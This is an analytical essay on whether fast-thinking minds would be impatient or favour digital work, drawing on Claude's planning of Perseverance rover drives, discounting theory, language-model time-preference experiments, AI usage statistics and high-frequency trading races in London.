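Drivers on Earth can't steer a Mars rover in real time. At a distance of 362 million kilometres, a signal takes about 20 minutes each way, so if a driver saw a rock on camera, the command to avoid it would arrive about 40 minutes after the picture was taken. Human planners instead study the terrain and mark a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send the whole route at once and find out later how the drive went. Between waypoints, a program on the rover steers around obstacles without waiting for Earth.

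In December 2025, an AI model chose a Mars rover's waypoints for the first time. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude models to plan two drives for Perseverance. The AI analysed orbital images and slope maps, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then reviewed and revised the waypoints.

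The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. They also made small changes to the route. Ground-level photographs, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

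We can't tell from two successful drives whether Claude plans better or worse than the human planners, who would probably have got the rover across too. But the correction in the corridor is informative, because it came from an observation that Claude lacked, and more thinking about the orbital images might not have revealed the problem.

According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that planning with Claude will take half as long, and Anthropic expects them to use the time saved for more drives. This goes against the idea that a fast-thinking mind would act rarely. If planning time limits the number of drives, faster planning leads to more of them, each checked as thoroughly as before.

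General-purpose equipment has also let operators find new uses for the rover Curiosity while it was on Mars. The mechanism that pushed its drill into rock failed in December 2016. Engineers practised on a copy of the rover until they could drill by pushing with the whole robotic arm, and Curiosity drilled into rock again in May 2018. Scientists also used its navigation accelerometers to measure gravity and work out the density of the rock under the rover.

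### Chess by correspondence

Correspondence chess is probably the purest case of long deliberation between acts. Players send their moves over the internet, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use chess programs. A common time limit is 50 days for ten moves, an average of five days a move. A program that examines ten million positions a second could examine more than four trillion in five days. Even when the computer does most of the analysis, it still takes effort from the player, who has to decide which lines to examine and when to stop.

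Nothing on a chess board is hidden, so a simulated game follows the same rules as a real one. A player can calculate everything except what the opponent will do. Players can prepare for this with conditional moves, which the server plays if the opponent makes a particular move.

Both players analyze so much that they rarely make a mistake their opponents can punish, and the great majority of top-level games end in draws. The analysis still helps, because a player who skipped it would lose more often. Most experts think that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, no amount of thought can force a win against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

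Correspondence chess players must still move on every turn, however long they think first, so the slow pace doesn't lead to fewer moves. We can see from their games that they act with more care, but not whether they would choose to act less often.

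## Whether a fast mind would be impatient

A correspondence chess player may wait five days for a reply. A mind at s = 1,000 could fit nearly 14 years of thinking into the same wait, so it's natural to expect that it would want to hurry things along. But an agent can prefer a benefit sooner for several different reasons, and speed affects each of them differently:

- It may value a benefit less just because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference.
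- It may not be there to benefit when the time comes.
- It may have a good use for the benefit in the meantime, and lose that by waiting (the opportunity cost).
- It may find waiting tedious.

Suppose an agent with no pure time preference can have 100 now or 110 in a year. With no other reason to take the money early, it would wait. If there is a 12 per cent chance that someone will shut it down before the year is out, waiting is worth only about 97, so it takes the 100. It also takes the 100 if it can invest the money at 12 per cent, because that will grow to 112. Someone who sees only the choice might mistake it for impatience in both cases.

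A fire in the data centre is equally likely in any calendar year, however fast the mind runs. Other risks may grow with the amount of thinking. If a mind's goals drifted badly once in 10,000 subjective years, it would happen about once a decade at s = 1,000. Opportunity costs may rise too, because a fast mind can put money or hardware to work almost at once. Tedium is the easiest to avoid, since a software mind can pause or think about something else. (Whether a long wait would be bad for it is a different question from what it would choose, and belongs with Mogensen's discussion of felt duration.)

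That leaves pure time preference, which depends on the clock the mind uses.

### Two clocks

An agent with discount rate ρ values a benefit that arrives after t years at e^(−ρt) times the same benefit now. If the rate is 2 per cent a year, it makes no difference for a human whether the year is subjective or calendar. For a mind at s = 1,000, 2 per cent per subjective year is 2,000 per cent per calendar year (ρ = 20), so a benefit loses half its value with every 12.7 calendar days of delay.

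| Delay before receiving 100 | Value now at 2% per calendar year | Value now at 2% per subjective year (s = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 | 99.98 |
| 1 day | 99.99 | 95 |
| 30 days | 99.8 | 19 |
| 1 year | 98 | 0.0000002 |

If this mind discounts future benefits by subjective time, it would refuse to spend 20 on a month-long experiment that was certain to return 100. If it discounts by calendar time instead, it is as patient as a person with the same discount rate. It would then experience itself as extremely patient, because a benefit would take almost 35,000 subjective years to lose half its value.

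### Lending between fast and slow minds

If fast minds discount by subjective time and slow ones don't, fast minds would tend to borrow from slow ones, on terms that both like. A human who discounts at 2 per cent a year will lend 100 for a month if the repayment is above 100.17. The fast mind in the table would agree to repay up to 529, because the repayment is more than 80 subjective years away.

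In one online discussion, a commenter suggested that ordinary humans could survive in an economy of fast minds by collecting this interest. Frank Ramsey argued something similar about people in 1928, that if they discount the future at different rates, the most patient end up with all the capital. Another commenter doubted that minds of very different speeds would deal with each other directly, because a slow lender couldn't keep track of who was creditworthy and a fast borrower wouldn't want to wait for the lender to decide. The commenter thought there might be layers of lenders in between. The worry about creditworthiness seems reasonable, since a one-month loan at s = 1,000 gives the borrower a human lifetime of thinking in which to lose the money or find a way out of the debt.

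Heavy borrowing wouldn't prove that fast minds are impatient. Even a perfectly patient mind would borrow at 10 per cent a month if it could use the money to rent hardware that earned 20 per cent.

### Where a discount rate comes from

An emulation would start with the time preferences of the person it was copied from. *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994) offers an evolutionary explanation of why people have such preferences. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should leave the parent indifferent between a benefit for itself and one twice as large for a child a generation later. The value of a benefit therefore halves every generation, which gives a discount rate of ln 2 divided by the length of a generation, or about 2 per cent a year. The model leaves out culture, though Rogers argues that this may not make its predictions much worse.

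We can't tell from the theory whether an emulation would discount delays by subjective time or by calendar time. Our ancestors all thought at about the same speed, so the two measures always matched and evolution had no chance to favour one over the other. Speeding up a brain would speed up its discounting if it judges delays by some internal process, but not if it judges them by dates and calendars, as people do with a mortgage. The same person may do both, using the internal process for snacks and dates for savings.

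The theory gives even less reason to expect 2 per cent in a mind that evolution didn't shape. If software minds competed by making exact copies of themselves, the factor of one half would disappear, because a copy shares everything with the original. Under Rogers's formula, a population that isn't growing would then have no discounting, provided the original and the copy have equal prospects. A growing population would discount at its growth rate, because an early copy becomes a larger share of the population than a late one. The growth rate would depend on how much calendar time it took to build computers for the copies.

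The online essay that estimated a millionfold speed-up also predicted that fast civilisations would turn inwards instead of exploring space, because light-years would seem so vast to a fast thinker. Several readers objected, and one argued that a machine's natural discount rate should depend on how long it expects to keep benefiting and on its planning horizon, the point beyond which its expectations are no better than guesses. The author tended to agree and said he hadn't meant to tie discounting to subjective time. He added, though, that it's hard to show why expected lifetime should always set the rate.

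The reader's suggestion mostly supports using the calendar clock. A machine that will last ten calendar years has those ten years to collect its benefits, however fast it thinks. Faster thought also does little to extend a weather forecast, as the formula for chaotic systems showed. But a short-lived agent could still be very impatient. An agent that cares only about what happens before its task ends this afternoon would place no value on a parcel that arrives tomorrow.

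Other readers pointed out that an AI with a long-term goal can wait, and that a few patient minds would be enough to settle space even if all the others stayed home. The second point applies wherever minds compete for something slow to acquire. Patient minds would come to hold more of it over time, so the typical mind may be a poor guide to what fast minds would do as a group.

### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

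Some of what looks like time preference may be bad forecasting. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe agents that are perfectly patient but can't see the future clearly. They estimate a future benefit by imagining it, and the further away it is, the larger the random error in what they imagine. A sensible agent therefore moves its estimate towards what is usual for benefits of that kind, which is the same correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t, only a fraction

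D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

of the difference from the usual value remains, on average. Here α is the variance of the error for a delay of one year, divided by the variance among benefits of that kind.

With α = 0.1, a benefit ten years away that is really 100 better than usual seems only 50 better. The agent would give it up for something 60 better today, and an onlooker who knew the true value would call the agent impatient. If the agent's forecasting errors had a tenth of the variance, the distant benefit would seem 91 better, and the agent would wait for it.

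Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment with monkeys that fits this explanation. In an abstract task on a computer, the monkeys acted as if rewards lost 10 per cent of their value with each second of delay. They hardly discounted at all in a foraging task that had the same timing but should be easier for monkeys to understand.

Gabaix and Laibson predict that agents will look more patient if they are more intelligent, have more experience, or spend more time thinking about the choice. A fast mind can do much more thinking than a human, so on this account it should look more patient. If it averaged 1,000 imagined futures with independent errors, it would cut α by a factor of 1,000. But extra thinking won't help if the mind lacks a fact that all the imagined futures depend on, and it won't remove any pure time preference the mind has.

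One way to tell poor foresight from a lack of self-control is to offer the agent a way to commit to a choice in advance. People who expect to give in to temptation may pay to put their savings out of reach. Gabaix and Laibson's agents also change their minds as a reward gets closer, but they do so because they can see the future more clearly, so they wouldn't want to commit in advance.

### Sleeping through the wait

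Discounting by the subjective clock gives odd results when a mind can slow down or pause, because its choice between the same two rewards can then depend on its speed setting. Suppose the mind in the table can have 60 now or 100 in 30 days. If it runs at s = 1,000 throughout, the later reward is worth only 19 to it, so it takes the 60. If it slows to s = 100, the later reward is worth 85 and it should wait. If it pauses until the reward arrives, no subjective time passes and the reward is worth the full 100.

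An operator could therefore make a mind patient just by slowing it down. Copies of one mind with identical values would also disagree about a shared project if they ran at different speeds. A slow copy would want to fund it, while a fast copy would think it worthless. They could agree if they all measured delays in calendar time.

Subjective discounting would also discourage a mind from thinking while it waits. Staying awake for the month would give it 82 years of thought but reduce the reward's present value by more than four fifths. Unless it valued thinking for its own sake, it would stay awake throughout only if that made the reward more than five times as large. Otherwise it should sleep as soon as another subjective year of thinking would raise the reward by less than 2 per cent. A faster processor wouldn't change this, because each subjective year of thought would still reduce the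 present value by about 2 per cent, so the mind would waste most of the advantage of its speed.

This is a strong reason for designers not to build a mind that discounts by subjective time, and for a mind that can change its own preferences to discount by physical time instead. Some minds might still discount by subjective time. An emulation, for example, might keep the habit from human life even though it makes little sense in its new circumstances. Pausing also wouldn't protect it from risks or opportunity costs, which continue during the pause.

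### Discounting in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the designer has to explicitly choose the unit of time used to measure delay. The usual method multiplies the value of a future reward by a fixed factor γ for every decision step until it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

How heavily an agent discounts a delayed reward depends on the length of its time step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, an agent that makes one decision an hour values a reward an hour away at 99 per cent of its full value. If the same agent makes a decision every second, that reward is 3,600 steps away and is worth practically nothing. A designer who wants the agent to decide 1,000 times as often without becoming less patient has to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.99999.

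Discounting by steps can also make an agent too patient. If it makes no decisions until a result arrives, a test that takes a minute and a test that takes a year are both one step away, so discounting gives it no reason to prefer the quicker one.

The alternative is to discount by elapsed time. If the next decision comes after a time τ, its value counts for e^(−ρτ). *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) gives a recent version of the full equation:

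V(s) = max E[∫₀^τ e^(−ρu) c(s, a) du + e^(−ρτ) V(s′)].

Here s is the current situation, not the speed-up factor. Its value is the expected return from the agent's best action a. That return is the reward the agent collects at rate c until its next decision, discounted by the time u at which it arrives, plus the discounted value of the new situation s′.

In one direct comparison, discounting per decision worked better than discounting by elapsed time, which seems the more obvious choice for a mind with slow feedback. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, trained a program to control six simulated lifts in a 15-floor university building. The program decides only when someone calls a lift. Calls may come within a tenth of a second of each other during the day and hours apart at night. Passengers waited less when the program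 discounted by a fixed factor per decision than when it discounted for every tenth of a second.

Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet give two reasons. First, a long gap at night lasts tens of thousands of tenths of a second, so the value of the next situation shrank to almost nothing, which made learning unstable. Second, little happens during a long gap, so the total reward between two decisions was about the same however long the gap lasted. Neither reason would apply to a laboratory where one experiment takes a day, another takes a year, and the delay matters to the people who need the results.

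Although its discounting did not depend on elapsed time, the program with the fixed factor still hurried, because its rewards included a penalty for every tenth of a second that each passenger spent waiting or travelling. An AI system can likewise hurry for the sake of the people it works for without being impatient itself.

### What language models choose

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard test that psychologists use to measure people's patience. It consists of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The impatience score, k, comes from a hyperbolic curve in which a sum that arrives after t days is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. Human comparison groups score about 0.013, which means valuing $100 in 30 days at about $72 today. The models' scores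 were three to eight times lower. At a fifth of the human score, $100 in 30 days is worth about $93 today.

*Artificial Finance* (2025) also found that seven models were at the patient end when compared with people from 53 countries. But four of them appeared to value a later benefit more than the same benefit sooner, which makes little economic sense and suggests the answers don't reflect a coherent preference.

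Other tests gave conflicting results on how coherent the choices are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or some multiple of it months later, and found that GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. Larger models' choices fitted that kind of curve better than smaller models' did. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the models may have learned the pattern from human writing. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used a more basic test of coherence, checking whether models chose the later sum more often when it was larger and less often when the delay was longer. Most of the models it tested didn't.

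Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models account for a deadline when choosing between rewards. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a stated deadline. When the deadline is between one and five years away, only the smaller sum can arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as Claude and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. A small model's choice of the later reward may therefore reflect a failure to account for the deadline rather than patience.

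Instructions can change the results a great deal. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could have one treat at once or a better reward if they waited. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decided minute by minute whether to eat a marshmallow for one point or hold out until the end for two. In 19,200 runs, 76 per cent held out and 12.5 per cent ate at the start. Much of the impatience came from the roles the researchers assigned. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for an agent told it was a child as for one told it was an adult. When the researchers assigned neither an age nor a craving, nearly every agent waited.

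*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which multiplied the odds that it would favour long-term answers over short-term ones by about 3.4.

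More thinking didn't reliably make the models more patient, although Gabaix and Laibson's theory would suggest that it should. Step-by-step reasoning made a four-billion-parameter model favour the present more and an eight-billion-parameter model favour it less. In the marshmallow test, agents that had to question themselves before each decision had 42 per cent higher odds of eating than agents that could choose whether to do so. These are small models, though, and the agents in the marshmallow test had nothing to forecast, because the rules stated both rewards.

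It isn't clear whose patience these experiments measure. *EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. A good adviser would compare the offer with what the user could earn from a bank, and that answer would reveal nothing about the adviser's own patience. Cook, Modig and colleagues say in *What Do LLMs Want?* that models don't want anything, but that training on human text and human feedback gives them tendencies that resemble preferences. These tendencies still matter in practice, because an agent that acts on them will make patient or impatient decisions.

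None of these experiments can show whether fast thinking makes a mind impatient, because none of them made a model wait. Manakina and colleagues told their agents that another minute had passed. A language model's choices depend on the text it receives, so faster hardware wouldn't change them, apart from chance variation, unless the text recorded how long things took. The speed of their hardware therefore doesn't determine how much today's models discount delayed rewards.

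Fast agents might still discount a future reward by the amount of work they do before it arrives. A researcher could test this by promising an agent a reward on a fixed date and varying how many steps of work it has to complete before then. If the agent became less willing to wait as the number of steps grew, even when the work was no harder or riskier, it would be discounting by something like subjective time.

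## Why fast minds might prefer purely digital work

Even a patient mind might favour work whose results come back quickly, because its speed is most useful there. If so, fast minds might stay inside computers, writing software or proving theorems, and leave laboratories and building sites to others. The argument has three premises:

1. Digital actions return results in milliseconds to minutes, while physical ones can take days or years.
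2. A fast mind gets more done per unit of its own time where results return quickly.
3. It can serve its goals there.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects a mind that sees the world in slow motion to prefer digital objects and to work in the information economy. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, such a mind might cope by being "very tiny, or virtual". Being tiny would also let it do quick physical work.

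Hanson expects most emulations to work in virtual offices. At s = 1,000, a half-hour drive across a city would last three subjective weeks, so he expects emulations to make goods very close to where they use them. He also expects very little space travel, since a seven-month flight to Mars would last 583 subjective years.

An emulation could pause during the flight, but it would have another reason to stay at home. Hanson expects the emulation economy to double every few weeks. If it doubled once a month, money invested at home would grow 128-fold in seven months, and the trip would have to earn more than that. Such growth would discourage any investor from backing slow projects, however fast or slow the investor thinks.

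### How many rounds fit in a day

Suppose each round of feedback needs an hour of human thought and nobody takes breaks. The delays below are rough examples. In the web experiment, a busy shop shows visitors two versions of a page and checks which sells more.

| Work and feedback delay | Rounds per day for a human | Rounds per day at s = 1,000 | Gain from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile and test a program (1 minute) | 24 | 1,358 | 58 times |
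| Web experiment (1 hour) | 12 | 24 | 2 times |
| Delivered part (1 day) | 0.96 | 1 | 4% |
| Cell culture (10 days) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Clinical trial (1 year) | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.01% |

Fast thinking greatly speeds up work on the program but barely shortens the trial. Even programming is slow for this mind, though, because a one-minute test lasts nearly 17 subjective hours. The mind would spend 94 per cent of the day waiting for its programs. It would need results in 0.06 seconds to spend the same share of its time waiting as the human does. Engineers can often shorten a software test by using more or faster computers, but they can't make cells grow a thousand times faster.

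The first premise also has exceptions. Training a large AI model can take months, while PoLARIS, the automated crystal laboratory, gets a physical result every six minutes. A lot of digital work also has to wait for people. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude waiting for human input. If so, even infinitely fast agents would shorten a session by only 20 per cent, while halving the time people take to respond would shorten it by 40 per cent.

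### Pauses and physical goals

The second premise is false for a mind that can pause. If it thinks for an hour of its own time and then stops until the result arrives, it gets one result per subjective hour from any kind of work in the table. The slow kinds still produce fewer results per calendar day, as they do for everyone.

A mind that prefers to stay busy can run more physical projects. At s = 1,000, each cell culture needs 3.6 seconds of its attention every ten days, so it could direct 240,000 cultures at once, but it would run out of incubators long before reaching that number. With only a hundred incubators, it would finish the work in six minutes and probably spend the rest of the ten days on something digital.

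A fast mind therefore rarely has to give up physical work to do digital work. It might spend more than 99 per cent of its thinking on software and still care mainly about the cultures. So the time an agent spends on a kind of work is a poor guide to what it prefers.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the mind's goal. A mind that wants to prove a theorem can do all the work on a computer. A mind that wants to build houses could earn money from software and pay builders. Its own actions would then all be messages and payments, but it would still have to wait for the houses to be built.

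Remote-controlled laboratories and factories make the line between digital and physical work even less clear. When GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots, it produced plans and received data, much as it would when working with a program, except that each round took weeks. The argument depends on how long feedback takes, and a laboratory with a digital interface can be as slow as one without.

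### When the physical step becomes the valuable one

The argument also leaves out prices. Suppose a company sells tested drug candidates for 1,000 each. Every candidate needs a design, which takes 4.8 hours of human thought, and a laboratory test, which costs 100 in materials. The laboratory can run ten tests a day.

| | One mind at human speed | One mind at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Designs it can produce per day | 5 | 5,000 |
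| Tests the laboratory can run per day | 10 | 10 |
| Candidates sold per day | 5 | 10 |
| Daily income after materials | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Value of being able to make one more design a day | 900 | 0 |
| Value of being able to run one more test a day | 0 | 900 |

Thinking a thousand times faster only doubles the company's income, because the fast mind produces ten designs in under three minutes and the laboratory can't test more than ten a day. Extra designs have a little value if the mind can predict which will work, since it can then send only the most promising ones for testing. But it should also look for ways to increase the laboratory's capacity. If 1,000 subjective hours of planning, or one hour by the clock, made room for an eleventh daily test, the company would earn another 900 a day.

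Competition would strengthen this effect. If many fast minds sold designs, the price of a design would fall towards the cost of computing it, while laboratories could charge more for their scarce tests. A mind looking for profit would then try to build laboratories, speed them up or reduce the number of tests needed.

However, people might buy so much more digital work at the lower price that they spend more on it in total. Which effect is larger depends again on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose output follows the equal-weights formula for thought and experiments, and each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output. Thought and experiments each start with half of the income. If thought then increases a thousandfold, its share falls to 0.1 per cent if σ is 0.5, stays at half if σ is 1, and rises to 97 per cent if σ is 2. The bottleneck argument therefore works only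 if experiments are hard to replace with thought.

Hanson's forecast includes a physical bottleneck. He bases his estimate of the economy's doubling time partly on how long factories need to reproduce their own mass. Most of his emulations work in virtual offices, but the economy around them can't grow faster than factories can build machines.

Effort at Anthropic is already moving to a bottleneck, though the scarce input there is human attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on this rose from 10 to 22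 per cent. Technical staff who manage nobody also spent 16 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier. The evidence comes from a single company that was studying itself and sells the agents, but it's what we'd expect if abundant digital work made coordination and judgement scarcer.

### What people use AI for

Fast minds don't yet choose their own work, so the nearest evidence is the work today's AI systems do. Anthropic sampled a million conversations in February for its March 2026 Economic Index report, and its June 2026 report covers the spring. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* gives a figure for agents on Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies build Claude into their software. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) covers a marketplace for many companies' models. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages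 Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the figure for ChatGPT.

| Service and date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat website, February 2026 | Conversations on computer and mathematical tasks | 35% |
| Claude's chat and office agent, spring 2026 | Conversations that produce code or other technical work | about 17% |
| Anthropic's public API, early 2026 | Agents' tool calls for software engineering | about 50% |
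| OpenRouter, November 2025 | Tokens used for programming | about 50% |
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | Messages about programming | 4.2% |

These figures measure different things. A coding session uses far more tokens than most conversations, so counting tokens makes software look larger than counting conversations would. On Claude, a work conversation about building an app typically uses about 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. The ChatGPT figure probably understates how much OpenAI's products as a whole are used for software. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which follows the same kind of personal account up to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and warns that it probably undercounts technical work.

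Computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30 per cent of Claude's use in Anthropic's June report, compared with 4 per cent of American jobs. Construction, transport and food preparation have smaller shares of use than of jobs. But management, which involves little physical work, also has a smaller share of sessions (4 per cent) than of jobs (7 per cent), so being digital, or nearly so, isn't enough to give a kind of work a large share of use.

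OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people use personal ChatGPT accounts mostly for practical guidance, writing and information. Making or analysing images and other media accounts for 7.8 per cent of messages and is growing fastest. Nearly all of this work is digital, in that ChatGPT produces text or pictures, but people may use the results for physical tasks they do themselves, such as cooking. People ask Claude for recipes 2.3 times as often as usual at six in the evening.

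AI systems have little choice but to work digitally, because few can command a robot that cooks. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in operation. Most of these robots repeat a narrow set of movements in places that engineers have arranged for them. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, but it didn't always succeed. A language model agent that needed a new physical job done would usually have to ask a person or use a specialised machine.

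### Why software comes first

An AI's preference for quick results is one possible explanation for the lead of software, but there are at least four others:

- **Training data.** Programmers have published huge amounts of code, while nobody has recorded nearly as much of the movement and touch involved in physical work.
- **Automatic checking.** A computer can run a program and report whether it passes its tests.
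- **Access.** An agent can reach a programmer's files and tools through a terminal, while a hospital's records may sit in several systems with strict permissions.
- **Customer demand.** Programmers are expensive to employ and were among the first to adopt these products.

Most of these reasons explain why software is ahead of building work, but it's harder to explain why software is ahead of other desk work. By a measure Anthropic uses in its labour market research, language models could in theory do 94 per cent of computer and mathematical tasks and 90 per cent of office and administrative tasks. People have also published plenty of business writing, so a general abundance of text doesn't account for the difference.

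Automatic checking seems a better explanation, particularly for agents. If a program fails a test, the agent can correct it at once, while only a person can say whether a sales letter has the right tone. Checking also helps during training, because developers can have a model attempt millions of programming problems and reward the attempts that pass. They can't collect nearly as many physical attempts if each one takes ten days. Quick feedback could therefore make AI systems better at digital work even if they had no preference for it. Formal proofs would help separate the effect of checking from that of training data, since a computer can verify them but people have written far fewer of them than programs.

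Customers and products seem to explain much of the difference in how often people use Claude and ChatGPT for programming. Both can write programs, but programming's share of use is about eight times as high on Claude's website. The dates and categories differ, so the true ratio is uncertain, but it would be odd if one model liked programming that much more than the other. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Anthropic found a similar shift between its own products. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent on Claude's website and rose by 14 per cent in the API. Programming also grew from 11 to about 50 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in six months, probably more because of better coding agents and the people who adopted them than because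 of a sudden change in models' preferences.

People also choose most of the work. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. According to the online newsletter Sensemaker, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do in a typical session, while Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. None of the usage figures comes from agents that were free to choose between writing a program and growing a cell culture.

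### How to detect a preference

A researcher could give agents that choice. The tasks would have to offer the same reward, and the agent would have to be equally good at them, or it might choose programs only because training had made it better at programming. The researcher could then change the delays:

| Choice offered | An agent that prefers digital work | An agent that prefers quick results |
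|---|---|---|
| Program with results in a minute, or laboratory test with results in a day | Program | Program |
| Both with results in a minute | Program | Either |
| Program with results in a day, or laboratory test with results in a minute | Program, unless the preference is weak | Laboratory test |

The first choice resembles the one that fast minds usually face, and it can't separate the two preferences. The other two can.

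If the agent prefers quick results, the researcher could check whether its speed is the reason by offering to pause it until the results arrive. An agent that disliked only the subjective wait should no longer mind the delay, but one that needed the results by Friday should still choose the quicker test.

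## High-frequency trading as a case of machine speed in a slower world

For about two decades, firms have used high-frequency trading programs to place and cancel orders in financial markets within small fractions of a second. The firms rarely hold what they buy for long. Exchanges record every order, so researchers can check what these programs do among much slower people, although nobody has yet offered fast agents a free choice of work.

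### Why being first pays

Most exchanges keep an electronic list of the offers to buy and sell each share, called a limit order book. A limit order gives a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If the book already contains a matching offer, the exchange carries out the trade at once. Otherwise the order waits until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. The exchange fills orders with the best price first, and fills orders at the same price from earliest to latest.

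Firms called market makers earn money by keeping offers to buy and to sell in the book. One that offers to buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.00 makes a penny on each share it both buys and sells. Investors pay this gap, the bid-ask spread, to trade immediately. The market maker's risk is that a share's value changes while the firm's old offer, now a stale quote, is still in the book.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that exchanges' own rules reward firms for being the first to act on stale quotes. An exchange accepts orders at any instant and processes them one at a time, so even if every firm learns the same news at the same moment, one firm's order is processed first.

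### One race, step by step

Suppose a market maker is offering 400 shares at £10.00 in London. A jump in American share prices then makes each of the London shares worth half a penny more.

1. Programs at several firms receive the American price at about the same time. Each has a rule, written beforehand, for how far the London share should move.
2. Firm A's program sends an order to buy 400 shares at £10.00. Firm B's identical order reaches the exchange 8 microseconds (millionths of a second) later. The market maker's message cancelling the offer arrives 30 microseconds after A's order.
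3. The exchange's computers check the messages and put them in a single line.
4. The matching engine, the program that carries out trades, takes A's order first and gives A all 400 shares.
5. B's order expires because there are no shares left at that price. The market maker gets a reply that it's too late to cancel.
6. A holds shares worth £2 more than it paid, and the market maker has lost £2.

These times are invented but typical of the races that *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) found on the London Stock Exchange. The exchange usually took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the quickest firms needed at least another 29 to react to the outcome. All three traders therefore acted before any of them could get feedback, and B and the market maker could not have seen A's order in time to give up.

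### Races in London

Ordinary market data omit failed orders because they never change the order book. Aquilina and colleagues instead used about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange, covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted an event as a race when at least two traders acted on the same offer, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second acted too soon to be reacting to the first.

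A share in one of the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The first winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median gap was 46 microseconds. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for about 22 per cent of the value traded. In 4 per cent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first but went through a slower computer inside the exchange.

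The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races looked unprofitable a second later, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year. Market makers pass the losses on through wider spreads, which costs other investors roughly £50 for every £1 million they trade. A household investing £10,000 would pay only about 50 pence, so the cost matters mainly to large investors such as pension funds.

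These estimates depend heavily on how close together two orders must be to count as a race:

| Longest gap allowed | Races per large share per day | Share of all trading | Cut in trading costs if races ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| 200 microseconds | 522 | 19% | 14% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

The main estimate, a 17 per cent cut, uses a limit that varies with the exchange's processing time. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on the definition used. It is based on the assumption that other countries' markets resemble one London exchange over nine weeks, and it excludes currencies, bonds and futures.

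### Cables and microwave towers

Once a program reacts within microseconds, most of the remaining delay comes from the distance its messages travel. Futures on American share indexes are traded in Chicago, while the computers that trade the shares are in New Jersey, about 1,200 kilometres away. In 2010 a company opened a private fibre-optic cable between the two. Its straighter route cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) puts the cable's cost at $300 million.

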